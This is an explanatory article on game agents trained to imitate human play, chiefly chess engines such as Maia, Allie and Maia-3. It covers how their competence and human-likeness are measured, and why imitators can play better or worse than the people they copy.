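# Human-likeness and competence in game agents trained to imitate people

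## Two goals for a game agent, and how each is measured

A human-like game agent is a program that plays a game the way people do, including their mistakes. Most game programs are designed to win instead. Researchers have built human-like agents for chess, Go, first-person shooters, the negotiation game Diplomacy and the cooperative card game Hanabi, and they evaluate them on competence and human-likeness. Competence is how well an agent achieves the goal of the game, measured by its rating, win rate or score. Human-likeness is how closely its behaviour resembles that of people, measured either by how well it predicts human actions or by having people judge its behaviour.

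The two goals call for different moves where people tend to make mistakes. Maia Chess' *Introducing Maia* (2020), the announcement of a family of programs that predict human moves, gives an example from chess. White has a large advantage and can advance a pawn to b6, where it attacks the black queen. The move is tempting but wrong, because the queen can capture on c5 and most of White's advantage disappears. The correct move is to capture on a6 with the pawn, which forces open that side of the board. In the actual game, White advanced the pawn. An agent built to win should capture on a6, while an agent built to imitate that player should advance the pawn. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) distinguishes the question "What move should be played?" from "What move will a human play?", and then narrows the second to a human of a given skill level.

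Equal strength does not show that a program plays like a person. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg point out that a person and a program can perform equally well overall and still make very different decisions case by case. A program that played perfectly for thirty moves and then gave away a piece at random might earn the same rating as an average club player without sharing that player's habits.

Human-like agents have several uses. Players want practice partners at their own level, and a coaching tool can show learners the kind of move that someone of their strength would make. Dziwniel and Lu (2026), in *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess*, list this use alongside cheat detection. In team games, people need partners whose actions they can anticipate. Game studios can test a level on simulated players before real people play it. Psychologists use models of play to study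 decisions. For example, *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (2025) compares several models with the moves people chose in games that were new to them. The last use is in oversight, people's ability to foresee, check and correct what an agent does. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, suggest that matching an agent's skill to its human partners could be valuable where imperfect humans must oversee superhuman systems. This suggestion concerns other domains, and their chess experiments do not test it.

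### How an agent chooses a move

A policy is the rule that gives an agent's probability of each action in each situation. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, distinguishes deterministic policies, which return a single action for each situation, from stochastic ones, which spread probability over the available actions. People as a group follow a stochastic policy. In an invented example, players of a certain strength who reach the position above advance the pawn 50% of the time, capture on a6 30% of the time and play a third move 20% of the time. Their collective policy at that position gives these moves probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

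Behavioural cloning trains a policy by supervised learning to predict the actions people took in recorded games. Santana (2025) describes the steps in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*. The programmer splits the recorded games into pairs of a situation and the action the person took there. A neural network receives the situation and outputs one number per possible action, and the softmax function converts these numbers into probabilities. Training then adjusts the network's weights, a small batch of pairs at a time, to make the actions people took more probable. After enough examples, the network also gives sensible probabilities in positions that no recorded game contains, which is essential in chess because most positions occur only once.

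Santana notes that the method ordinarily assumes an expert who acts optimally, as when a skilled operator demonstrates a task to a robot. Designers of human-like game agents drop that assumption. If half the players in the data advance the pawn to b6, a good clone gives that mistake a probability of one half. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) describes the aim of imitation learning as replicating the demonstrator, and in general designers do not intend the learner to do better.

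Self-play uses no human examples. The agent plays against or alongside copies of itself, receives a reward at the end of each game (in chess, typically +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss) and shifts its policy towards actions that led to higher reward. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of AlphaGo Zero, a Go program trained without human data. In the pawn position, self-play would lower the probability of the advance to b6 for as long as that move kept leading to losses, regardless of how often people play it.

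Either kind of policy can be combined with search, which looks ahead through possible continuations before choosing an action. In the traditional chess program that Plaat describes, a search function generates the legal moves and the successive replies to them, down to a fixed depth. An evaluation function then gives each final position a number, based largely on the pieces left on the board. The program works back from those numbers, taking the highest value on its own turns and the lowest on the opponent's. A search two half-moves deep is enough to reach the position in which the black queen has taken on c5. Deeper searches take much more computation. *The Many Challenges of Human-Like Agents in Virtual Game Environments* (Świechowski and Ślęzak, 2025) gives an average of about 35 moves per chess position, so four half-moves already produce some 1.5 million lines of play. Many newer programs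 therefore sample promising lines and skip the rest. A cloned policy on its own rates the advance as likely because people played it, without checking what follows.

The last setting is temperature, which controls how an agent turns its probabilities into a choice. The agent raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they sum to one. At a temperature of one, it draws its move at random in the proportions of its policy. At lower temperatures it chooses its most likely action more often, and as the temperature approaches zero it always does. At T = 0.5, for example, the human proportions 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 become about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11. The same trained network can therefore play quite differently at different temperatures, so a statement about how a cloned agent plays means little unless it includes the temperature.

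### Measuring competence

A win rate depends on the opposition, so chess and many other games use Elo ratings, a scale on which the difference between two players' ratings gives their expected score. A win counts as 1, a draw as one half and a loss as 0. If a player's rating exceeds the opponent's by d points, the player's expected score per game is

1/(1+10^(-d/400)).

A player rated 200 points above an opponent has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(-200/400)), which is 1/1.316, or about 0.76. Players with equal ratings each have an expected score of 0.5. Over a hundred games, 76 wins and 24 losses would give the same average score of 0.76 as 52 wins and 48 draws.

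After each game, a player's rating changes by a fixed multiple of the difference between the actual and the expected score. With a multiple of 32, a player rated 1500 who beats one rated 1700 had an expected score of 0.24 and gains 32 × (1 − 0.24), or about 24 points. Researchers can also use the formula to estimate a rating from a score. An agent that scores 75% against opponents rated 1500 is performing at roughly 1690.

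An Elo rating has meaning only within the pool of players who produced it. Much of the research on human-like chess uses games from the website Lichess, whose rating system descends from Elo's. A Lichess rating of 1500 does not necessarily indicate the same strength as a World Chess Federation rating of 1500.

### Measuring human-likeness by prediction

Move-matching accuracy is the share of positions in which a model's most likely move is the one the human played. Researchers measure it on human games that the model never saw in training. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) calls it the standard metric for human emulation.

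Measured accuracy depends on which positions are tested. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg discard the first ten half-moves of every game, which removes most memorised openings. They also discard every move by a player with less than 30 seconds left. Dziwniel and Lu keep the hurried moves because they study the effect of the clock. Accuracy figures are comparable only if they come from the same test positions.

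Nor is 100% within reach. As Maia Chess observes, even one person may choose differently on meeting the same position twice. In the pawn position, where people divide 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the best possible model names the human move half the time. An agent that always advances the pawn achieves that 50%. Now take an agent that draws its move at random in the human proportions. It agrees with the human only when two independent draws coincide, and the chance of that is

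0.5 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.38.

The second agent matches people 38% of the time, yet over many games it advances, captures and plays the third move exactly as often as they do. The first agent makes the same mistake every time, unlike the human population. The agent that best predicts people's moves is therefore not the one that plays most like them. In general, an agent's matching rate is an average of the human move probabilities, weighted by the agent's own, so it is highest when the agent always plays the most common human move.

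Which agent is better depends on what it is used for. A coach who wants one best guess at a pupil's next move should use the top choice. A practice partner that always made its top choice would repeat itself from game to game, so sampling suits it better.

Researchers judge the whole policy by log loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability a model gave to the action the human took. Lower is better. With natural logarithms, the loss at a position is 0.69 if the model gave the human's move a probability of 0.5, 2.30 if it gave 0.1, and infinite if it gave zero. A few human moves that were given zero or near-zero probability can therefore dominate the average, as *Classifier Calibration* (2021) warns. Behavioural cloning commonly minimises log loss during training.

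Log loss is a strictly proper scoring rule, which means its expected value is lowest only when the model's probabilities equal the true ones. Accuracy lacks this property because, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) explains, it scores only the final pick and discards the probabilities behind it. Four policies for the pawn position show the difference.

| Policy | Advance / capture / third move | Chance that a sampled move matches the human's | Expected log loss |
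|---|---|---|---|
| Always the likeliest move | 1 / 0 / 0 | 50% | infinite |
| Human proportions at temperature 0.5 | 0.66 / 0.24 / 0.11 | 42% | 1.09 |
| Human proportions at temperature one | 0.5 / 0.3 / 0.2 | 38% | 1.03 |
| All three moves equally likely | 0.33 / 0.33 / 0.33 | 33% | 1.10 |

Move-matching accuracy is 50% for each of the first three policies because they all have the same top choice. Log loss is lowest for the third, whose probabilities match the human ones. Its log loss is still 1.03, not zero, because human play itself varies. Any other policy's log loss exceeds 1.03 by the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's probability distribution is from the human one.

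Some papers report a measure between the two, which *UniMaia* (Siu and Istead, 2026) calls expected accuracy. It is the average probability that the model assigned to the human move. Expected accuracy takes more of the policy into account than top-choice accuracy does, but it corresponds to the third column of the table and rises as a policy overstates the probability of its top move. A gain in expected accuracy alone therefore does not show that a model's probabilities have come closer to human ones.

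Most positions supply only one human move, so nobody observes proportions like 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for them. Log loss still works because it needs only the probability the model gave to the move that was played, and averaging over many thousands of positions makes up for having one move in each. But the average doesn't show where a model goes wrong. Dziwniel and Lu note that accuracy alone does not reveal whether a model's mistakes are human-like. Two models can miss the human move equally often while one chooses better moves than people do and the other chooses worse ones. So they also sample moves from the model at temperature one, use a strong chess engine to score how much each move gives away, and compare the scores with those of human moves in the same positions.

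### Verdicts by human judges

Prediction scores assess each decision separately, so they can miss unhumanlike patterns across decisions. Suppose people choose among three moves in the proportions 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. These players might each vary their choice, or they might form three groups, each with a fixed habit. An agent that samples afresh at every move matches the proportions in both cases, but in the second it may switch between styles as no single player would. Siu and Istead acknowledge that benchmark scores may not fully reflect how human an agent seems in play, or how coherent its style is.

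The alternative is to ask people to judge how human-like an agent is. Świechowski and Ślęzak cite two definitions of a human-like agent, one that requires behaviour "indistinguishable from human players" and one that requires only the feeling that a human is in control. Judges can assess either, for instance in a bot Turing test, where they try to tell a bot from a human player by its behaviour in the game. They can consider anything they notice, including pauses, aimless wandering and when a player gives up. Zhang and colleagues likewise count thinking time and resignation as part of human-like chess, but a score based on moves alone ignores both.

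Judges' verdicts also have weaknesses, because they depend on what the judges expect a person to do and on whether the game leaves room for character. Świechowski and Ślęzak observe that players of noughts and crosses have so few choices that observers have little to go on. Verdicts can also disagree with measures of how well an agent predicts human actions. A bot might convince judges with a few conspicuous human habits and still predict human actions badly, while an excellent predictor that always played the action it rated most likely might seem mechanical to an opponent after a few games.

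## Chess engines that predict human moves

For years, developers weakened chess programs, or engines, so that ordinary players could beat them, by limiting how many moves ahead they could search. Lichess offered eight such versions of Stockfish, one of the strongest engines. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg tested whether an engine limited this way also makes the moves that weaker people make. They ran Stockfish at 15 search depths on positions from human games, with a separate test set for each 100-point rating band from 1100 to 1900.

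The versions matched the human move in only 33–41% of positions. All of them matched strong players more often than weak ones, and the deepest-searching version was about five percentage points more accurate for players rated 1900 than for players rated 1100. For players of almost any rating, one of the strongest versions gave the best predictions, even though it played far better than they did. Accuracy did not fall steadily with shallower search. On the players each version predicted best, it was 41.1% at depth 15, 35.4% at depth 5 and 39.1% at depth 1.

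Limiting a chess engine's search depth reduces how far ahead it can look but leaves its other abilities intact, so its mistakes differ from those of people who score equally well. An engine that looks two half-moves ahead still checks every legal move and every reply, so it rarely leaves its queen where the opponent can take it immediately, a mistake beginners often make. But it misses combinations several moves long, including standard ones that a club player recognises on sight.

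McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg also tried Leela, an open-source engine that learns by self-play. They made weaker versions by taking copies of the network from earlier in its training. The best of eight copies matched 46% of human moves, but no copy suited a particular level of player. A mid-strength copy matched about 40% of moves whether the players were rated 1100, 1500 or 1900. Newer engines have the same problem. Marcus (2026), in *Spending 10 months building the most human-like chess bot*, set Stockfish to each player's own rating and found that it matched the player's moves 24–40% of the time.

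### Maia

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg's alternative was Maia, which uses the same kind of neural network as Leela but learns from human games. They built nine training sets of 12 million Lichess games each, one for each 100-point rating band from 1100–1199 to 1900–1999, using only games in which both players were in the same band. They left out the fastest games and, as in the test sets, moves made in time trouble. They trained one network per band by behavioural cloning. Each network receives the position and the previous 12 half-moves, and outputs a probability for every move and an estimate of who will win.

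Maia predicts the move with the highest probability, without any search. Adding a small search of ten simulated continuations lowered its accuracy by 5–10 percentage points. The search steered Maia away from mistakes that people had made. Later programs restrict the search to keep it close to human play.

The nine Maia networks correctly predicted between 46% and 53% of human moves. The lowest accuracy, from the 1900 network on 1100-rated players, equalled the best result of any Stockfish or Leela version on any group. Unlike those engines, each Maia network was most accurate near the rating band it was trained on, usually slightly above it. The 1100 network peaked at 50.8% on players in the 1200s, and the 1900 network at 52.9% on players in the 1900s.

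Each pair of Maia networks that the researchers compared chose the same move in 65–79% of positions. Ratings matter most where a tempting move is wrong. Maia Chess reports that in one such position, the networks for players rated 1100 to 1400 predicted the tempting pawn advance to b6, while those for players rated 1500 to 1900 predicted the correct capture on a6.

Some human errors are typical of a level of play. When people made a terrible mistake, Maia's top choice matched the exact move in about a quarter of cases. It could not have done so this often if weaker players made good moves interrupted by random blunders.

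### Predicting blunders

A coach may care less about which move a pupil will play than about whether the pupil is likely to blunder. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg trained a separate network to predict blunders, which they defined as moves that cut the player's chance of winning by at least 10 percentage points. They estimated those chances by taking Stockfish's evaluation of each position and looking up how often Lichess players had won from positions with similar evaluations.

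The test contained equal numbers of blunders and other moves, so guessing would score 50%. The network scored 67.7% from the position alone, and 71.7% when it was also given the players' ratings, their remaining time and Stockfish's evaluation. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, scored 56.4% and 63.0% with the same two sets of inputs. Maia's move-prediction networks were far worse at predicting blunders than the specialised network.

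An accuracy of 71.7% on a balanced test would mean many false alarms in real games, where most moves are not blunders. If one move in ten is a blunder and the network is equally accurate on blunders and sound moves, then in 1,000 moves it would flag about 72 of the 100 blunders, but also about 255 of the 900 sound moves. Fewer than a quarter of its warnings would precede a blunder. A developer could raise the threshold for a warning, but the network would then miss more blunders.

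Groups were easier to predict than individuals. For positions that had occurred more than ten times, the best network predicted with 76.9% accuracy whether more than 10% of players had blundered there. Pooling many players' decisions averages out some of the chance in each one. However, almost all of these positions came from early or late in the game, because middlegame positions seldom recur.

### One network for all ratings

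The nine Maia networks were trained separately, so their predictions can change erratically from one rating to the next. In the same position, the 1300 network might predict the right move, the 1400 network a blunder, and the 1500 network the right move again. People do not usually improve that way, and a coach could not use such a sequence to show a pupil what to learn next.

*Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) replaced the nine networks with one, which receives the current position and both players' rating bands. The network represents each of the 11 bands with an embedding, a list of numbers it learns during training. The embeddings affect which features of the position the network weights most heavily. Tang and colleagues trained it on 169 million games and deliberately overrepresented games between players of unequal strength.

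Averaged over three rating groups, Maia-2 reached 53.25% accuracy on test games from the original Maia study, against 51.39% for the best single Maia network. Tang and colleagues trained a copy of Maia-2 on Maia's smaller dataset. It scored 52.74%, which suggests that nearly three quarters of the improvement came from the new design and the rest from extra data.

Maia-2's predictions were also much more consistent across ratings. The probability it gave the correct move rose with every step up in rating in 27% of positions, compared with 1% for the original networks. Changing the rating of the player to move altered the predicted move in up to 22% of positions, while changing the opponent's rating did so in at most 6%.

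Rating bands are still coarse. Maia-2 treats players rated 1510 and 1590 as the same, and puts everyone above 2000 in one group. A separate embedding for every possible rating would avoid this, but few games would be available to train each one. Allie, the engine that Zhang and colleagues built, and Maia-3, the 2026 successor to Maia-2, instead learn just two embeddings, one weak and one strong. They represent a player rated k by a blend of the two:

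e(k) = γ × e(weak) + (1 − γ) × e(strong).

In Allie, the weak embedding stands for a rating of 500 and the strong one for 3000, so a player rated k has γ = (3000 − k)/2500. A player rated 1500 has γ = 0.6 and gets 60% of the weak embedding and 40% of the strong one. If the weak embedding were (2, −1) and the strong one (−3, 4), this player's embedding would be (0, 1). Real embeddings are much longer, and Maia-3's have 128 numbers. Maia-3's weak and strong embeddings stand for ratings of 0 and 5000, so a player rated 1500 gets 70% of the weak embedding and 30% of the strong one.

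Every game helps to train both embeddings, and players with similar ratings automatically get similar blends. Tang and colleagues had preferred bands because behaviour does not change in proportion to rating. A model that uses a blend can still capture this, because the rest of the network can respond unevenly to an input that changes linearly with rating. For example, a particular blunder could remain likely up to 1400 and become rare by 1600. The blend can also be computed for ratings that no human has, but at 4000 Maia-3 would be extrapolating, because its training data contain no people who play at that level.

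### Adding thinking time and resignation

Zhang and colleagues designed Allie like a language model, with chess moves in place of words. It predicts the next move from the sequence of all the moves so far. They started from the trained weights of GPT-2, an OpenAI text model, and trained the network on 91 million Lichess blitz games from 2022 (typically three to five minutes per player).

Unlike Maia, Allie predicts how long a player will think before moving. Its predicted times had a correlation of 0.697 with the actual times and accounted for about half of the variation in them. The predictions tended to be too short, probably because most blitz moves take less than five seconds and long pauses are hard to foresee.

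Allie treats resignation as one more possible move. It resigns if resignation is more probable than any legal move and it predicts an almost certain loss. On recorded games, it resigned in 86.4% of the positions where the human resigned and in 0.1% of those where the human played on. Zhang and colleagues also gave Allie a search whose length depends on the predicted thinking time, and tested it in games against people.

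### Maia-3 and the common test

Monroe and colleagues built Maia-3 on Chessformer, a neural network design introduced in the same paper. Chessformer represents the board as 64 squares and uses attention, an operation that lets the calculation for each square use information from the others. Nearby words are often the most relevant in text, but a bishop in one corner of a chessboard can attack the opposite corner, so Chessformer adjusts the strength of the connection between each pair of squares according to the whole position. It outputs a score for each pair of starting and destination squares.

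Monroe and colleagues compared Maia-3 with earlier engines on a test set that Zhang and colleagues had assembled for Allie. It contains 884,049 positions from Lichess blitz games played in 2022, excluding the first five moves of each game and moves made in severe time trouble. The results below are for the networks without search.

| Model | Parameters | Move-matching accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Maia (the network closest to the player's rating) | 92 million in total | 51.6% |
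| Maia-2 | 23 million | 52.0% |
| Allie | 355 million | 55.7% |
| Maia-3, smallest version | 5 million | 55.4% |
| Maia-3, largest version | 79 million | 57.1% |

All the differences in the table are larger than chance would explain, given a margin of error of about 0.1 percentage points. They do not show how much each design contributed, because the models also learned from different games. Allie's training games came from the same year as the test, Maia-3's came from January 2023 to July 2025, and the original Maia's were a mixture of blitz and slower games. The comparison may also be unfair to Maia if the testers did not supply the previous moves, since supplying them added about three points in the original study. Monroe and colleagues list Maia as a model without history, although its networks were designed to use previous moves.

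Monroe and colleagues provide better evidence for Chessformer's design with an experiment that changed only how the network represents the relations between squares. The five-million-parameter version was 55.4% accurate with the new method, compared with 54.7% and 54.6% with two simpler ones. The largest version was also 1.7 points more accurate than the smallest.

The leading engines have since become about equally accurate. Marcus, the developer of Chessbook-1, compared his engine with Maia-3 and a new version of Allie on 28,000 blitz positions from September 2026, a date later than any of the three engines' training data. Allie 2.0 matched 57.5% of the players' moves, and Maia-3 and Chessbook-1 each matched 57.3%, differences too small to distinguish from chance. Allie 2.0 has 5.6 billion parameters, about 70 times as many as Maia-3.

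### Why accuracy stays far below 100%

Players with the same rating choose different moves in the same position, so even a perfect model that knows only the position and the ratings can only predict the most common move, as in the pawn position. The tie between engines of such different sizes suggests they are close to this limit, at least for the kind of information they use.

The limit on prediction accuracy depends on the position and the player. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg found that accuracy rises when one move is much better than the alternatives, as when a player can simply recapture a piece. Accuracy also rises with the player's skill. In Marcus's blitz test, the three leading engines matched 47–49% of moves by players rated below 1000 and about 63% of moves by players rated above 2600. A larger network helped most with strong players. Monroe and colleagues suggest that weak players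 are easy to model but inconsistent, so improving the network soon stops helping, while strong players are more consistent but the reasons for their moves are harder to capture.

More information about the circumstances can raise the limit on prediction accuracy. Take again the invented position in which 50% of players advance the pawn, 30% capture and 20% play a third move. Suppose half of the players are short of time and divide 70%, 20% and 10% among these moves, while the others divide 30%, 40% and 30%. A model without clock data does best by always predicting the advance, and is right 50% of the time. A model with clock data can predict the advance for hurried players and the capture for the rest. It is right 70% of the time for the first group and 40% for the second, an average of 55%. The improvement comes from telling the two groups apart, since the players behave the same way whether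 or not the model has clock data.

A player's previous moves also help predict the next one. Someone who has just moved a knight towards the enemy king probably intends to continue the attack, and earlier mistakes may show what the player tends to overlook. In Monroe and colleagues' smallest model, adding the seven preceding positions raised accuracy from 54.0% to 55.4%, but going back 31 positions brought no further gain. The added positions helped most with weak players. Models of a single player go further and learn from that person's past games.

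Kumar S (2026), in *Otter*, measured the effects of recent moves and the clock separately. Otter is a network with 15.3 million parameters that learned from 117 million rapid games, which are slower than blitz. It receives the last 20 moves, the type of time limit and the share of time left on the clock. A version with only the position and ratings matched 47.6% of human moves. Adding recent moves raised this to 52.9%, and then adding the time inputs raised it to 55.2%. The time inputs added between 2.1 and 2.5 percentage points in every rating band.

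Kumar S tested Otter on 1.1 million rapid positions from February 2025, including openings, with 100,000 from each of 11 rating bands. This test differs from the one used for the table above, so Otter's 55.2% does not belong there. Kumar S did not run Maia-2 on the same positions, but compared Otter with the 53.25% that Tang and colleagues had published for Maia-2 on their own test. The reported two-point lead over Maia-2 is therefore unreliable.

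Otter's three versions can be fairly compared with each other because they were tested on the same positions. Including recent moves improved Otter's accuracy by 5.2 percentage points, compared with 1.4 for Maia-3. Otter's position-only version did especially poorly in the first ten half-moves, where it matched 39.5% of human moves, and Maia-3's test excludes those half-moves. Kumar S concludes that ignoring history is the main weakness of position-only models, but Maia-3's smaller gain suggests that this depends on the network and the test.

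Extra context has not made blunders easy to predict. Kumar S reports that when Otter's top choice does not match the player's move, it is usually a sensible alternative, even where the player made a serious mistake. This is partly because players can blunder in many ways. If ten blunders each have a probability of 4% and one good move has 30%, the good move is the best single prediction, even though the blunders together are more likely.

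### One design for strength and human-likeness

Monroe and colleagues also used Chessformer to build a stronger engine, and they conclude that "human compatibility and task performance need not be opposing goals." Their evidence supports this conclusion for the design of the network. They trained a Chessformer network for Leela to predict the moves that Leela's search favoured in games it had played against itself. In matches of 2,000 games at each of three time limits, Leela was 105–112 Elo points stronger with this network than with an older one of similar size. Chessformer's new way of relating squares to each other had improved the prediction of human moves by 0.7 points over the simplest alternative, and the same change added 83 Elo points in a small network for strong play.

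But no single trained network achieved both goals. Maia-3 learned from human games and the Leela network from engine games, and they share no weights. *Maia-3* (2026), the announcement of the engine's public release, says readers can "just use Chessformer for everything", but they would need a different trained network for each purpose. The model's documentation, CSSLab's *Maia3 79M*, describes it as "not intended for maximum playing strength" and directs users who want a strong engine to Leela.

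The networks trained for strength do not appear to predict people well. Wizwand's *Chess Move Prediction on M1 first 10 plies omitted* (2026), a table of published results, lists an accuracy of about 43% for Leela's Chessformer networks, compared with 57% for Allie. The table is a secondary source, but the gap is consistent with the original Maia study's results for older versions of Leela. A better network design can improve learning from either kind of data, but predicting human moves and playing well will still conflict in positions where people tend to go wrong, such as the one with the pawn advance to b6.

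Monroe and colleagues also note that Maia-3 improved most over earlier models, by up to five percentage points, at predicting the moves of very strong players. They think this suggests that the method combines human-likeness with mastery. The two goals overlap more at that level, because experts play the best move more often. But the result measures prediction, and a model can predict most of the experts' moves correctly and still lose to them through a few bad mistakes.

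## Why an imitator can play better or worse than the people it copies

Behavioural cloning trains a policy only to predict human moves. In chess, clones of weak players tend to play better than those players, while clones of strong players tend to play worse. Averaging over many people makes a clone stronger because it removes mistakes that differ from person to person. But a clone plays worse than people where they find their moves by calculation, and its own errors can lead it into situations that its training data do not cover.

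### Averaging as a vote

Suppose a position offers two plausible moves and each player independently finds the better one 60% of the time. If three players vote, the majority is right when all three or exactly two of them find it:

0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.216 + 0.432 = 0.648.

A majority vote of three therefore picks the better move 64.8% of the time, a vote of eleven about 75%, and a vote of 101 about 98%.

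A cloned policy learns from the choices of many players. Suppose 60% of them choose the better move in a position. If the policy has learned the human proportions accurately, it gives that move a probability of 0.6. It then plays the move 60% of the time at a temperature of one, as the players do, but every time at a temperature near zero, because there it follows the majority.

With more than two moves to choose from, the best move can be the most common choice without winning a majority. If 30% of players find it and the rest divide evenly among seven inferior moves, each inferior move gets only 10%. A clone at near-zero temperature then always plays the best move, although 70% of the players it learned from miss it.

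The vote fails when people share a mistake. In the invented pawn position, 50% of players make the tempting advance and 30% make the correct capture. A clone makes the capture 30% of the time at a temperature of one and never at a temperature near zero. Adding voters makes this worse. If each player finds the better of two moves only 40% of the time, a majority vote of eleven players finds it about 25% of the time.

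Most blunders are spread across many different possible moves, so they are seldom a model's top choice. Kumar S describes this as a limitation of all earlier human chess models. It makes mistakes harder to predict, but it also helps an imitator win.

### When a clone can surpass every player in its data

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, worked out when such a gain is possible. (They are a different team from the one that built Allie.) They consider k players, whom they call experts regardless of strength, with policies f₁ to f_k. The reward for a move could be the resulting chance of winning, and R(f) is the average reward of policy f over a set of test positions. They assume that each expert supplies an equal share of the moves in every position and that the training data are unlimited. The policy with the lowest log loss is then the average of the experts' policies:

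f̂(y|x) = (1/k) × [f₁(y|x) + … + f_k(y|x)],

where f(y|x) is the probability of move y in position x. Transcendence means that the learned policy earns a higher average reward than the best single expert:

R(f̂) > max R(fᵢ).

Proposition 1 rules this out at a temperature of one. Averaging the policies also averages their rewards, so

R(f̂) = (1/k) × [R(f₁) + … + R(f_k)] ≤ max R(fᵢ).

If three players have average rewards of 0.50, 0.55 and 0.60, a clone that samples from their combined policy averages 0.55, which is more than the weakest player and less than the strongest.

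Let f_max be the policy that always plays the most likely move under f̂. By Proposition 2, the clone surpasses every expert at every temperature up to some τ between zero and one if and only if R(f_max) is greater than max R(fᵢ). Lowering the temperature therefore doesn't guarantee improvement, because the most likely moves must also be good enough.

For example, suppose one expert plays the best move in a position 40% of the time and blunder A 60%, while another plays the best move 40% of the time and blunder B 60%. A low-temperature clone of either expert would always blunder in this position. A clone of both would learn their average, which gives the best move 40% and each blunder 30%, so at low temperature it would always play the best move.

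Proposition 3 shows that even one expert is enough if the errors are random. This expert plays a random move with probability ρ and otherwise plays the best move. When a position has one best move and |Y| legal moves, the expert's probability of playing it is

1 − ρ + ρ/|Y|,

and the probability of each other move is ρ/|Y|. With 30 legal moves and ρ = 0.4, the best move has a probability of 61.3% and each of the others 1.3%. At a low enough temperature, a clone almost always plays the best move. Real players differ from this expert because their errors follow patterns. A beginner who overlooks long diagonal captures will do so repeatedly, and so will many other beginners.

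### The chess experiment

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues tested these predictions on Lichess games from January to October 2023. They trained 50-million-parameter networks on games between players rated no higher than 1000, 1300 or 1500. They called the networks ChessFormer, which is unrelated to Chessformer, the 2026 design behind Maia-3. Each network learned to continue the written record of a game one character at a time and was not given the board, the rules or the players' ratings.

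The researchers then estimated each network's rating from 100 games against each of three levels of Stockfish. At a temperature of 0.001, the networks capped at 1000 and 1300 both reached about 1500, although the paper elsewhere gives about 1450 for the first. The network capped at 1500 did not surpass its cap. The comparison with human ratings is indirect because the researchers had estimated Stockfish's ratings from games against Maia bots. Those estimates had margins of error of roughly 45 to 60 points, which is small compared with the first network's gain of 450 or 500 points but less so compared with the second's gain of 200.

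Most of the improvement came from a small number of positions. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues took 100 games by the network capped at 1000 and compared its moves at near-zero temperature with moves sampled from the same positions at a temperature of one. The lower temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per move, and by more than five points in some positions. The network chose Stockfish's preferred move 29.6% of the time at the lower temperature and 22.6% at the higher one. This fits the idea that weak players often play reasonably until they make a serious blunder, and that voting removes some of those blunders.

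To explain why the third network did not improve, the researchers measured how varied people's moves were in each set of games. They took positions with more than 100 recorded moves and calculated the normalised entropy, which is zero if everyone plays the same move and one if all legal moves are equally common. For example, if people play three moves in the proportions 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the entropy is 1.49 bits. The maximum with 30 legal moves is 4.91 bits, so the normalised value is 0.30. Average entropy was highest in the games capped at 1000 and lowest in those capped at 1500. The researchers suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a player rated 1500 who makes random errors, but that a player rated 1500 does not resemble one rated 2000 who makes random errors.

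This explanation is plausible, but three networks are not enough to establish it. The researchers could not measure variety in most of the middlegame, because the positions that recur often enough are mostly openings and endgames. Entropy also does not distinguish scattered errors from a popular mistake. In the pawn position, players choose varied moves, yet voting selects the wrong one. A more direct test would vary how much players' mistakes overlap while keeping their average strength the same.

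Zhang, Zhu and colleagues say that removing errors in this way is not evidence that a model can find solutions that human experts cannot. The 1500 rating in their chess experiment is still an ordinary human level.

### Players who know different things

Proposition 1 depends on the assumption that every expert contributes equally to every position. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up with several of the same researchers, drops this assumption. It shows that a clone can gain from specialists who contribute more data in the areas they know best.

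Suppose player A earns an average reward of 0.9 in open positions and 0.5 in closed ones, and player B does the reverse. Over an equal mixture of positions, each earns 0.7. If each supplies half the data everywhere, a clone at a temperature of one also earns 0.7. But if A supplies 80% of the moves in open positions and B supplies 80% in closed ones, the clone earns 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82. For two experts, Abreu and colleagues prove that such a gain requires

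E[(r_A(x) − r_B(x)) × (g_A(x) − g_B(x))] > 0,

where E is the average over test positions, r is a player's expected reward in position x, and g is that player's share of the data there. In other words, the better player in a position must tend to supply more of the moves. In the example the average is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24.

Abreu and colleagues tested their theory on facts about fictional people and places. They simulated experts who each wrote about these facts and were sometimes wrong. In one experiment, each of 100 experts knew 20% of the facts and gave random wrong answers to the rest. A language model trained on their writing answered more than 80% of questions correctly at a temperature of zero. At a temperature of one, its accuracy stayed close to that of the individual experts. In another experiment, each expert knew just 1% or 10% of the facts, but the model became almost perfectly accurate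 when there were enough experts and they wrote mainly about what they knew.

Combining knowledge was harder. When questions required two facts that no single expert knew together, the model answered 34% correctly, compared with 20% for a simple guessing rule. Its accuracy exceeded 60% when it wrote out the intermediate step. These experiments show that the mechanisms can work, but the researchers designed the experts' errors to be independent or specialised, so the results do not show how often chess players' errors have those properties.

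### Where people calculate

Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, compared the Lichess ratings of the original Maia bots with those of the players they imitated. The weakest bots seemed to play better than the people they copied, which the researchers attribute to averaging. Training on stronger players improved the bots, but by much less than the difference between the players. The strongest Maia, trained on players rated 1900–1999, played clearly below their level even at a low temperature, and the researchers estimate the shortfall at hundreds of Elo points. In Go, pure imitators had not exceeded a middling expert level on online servers, although they were trained on games by top experts and masters.

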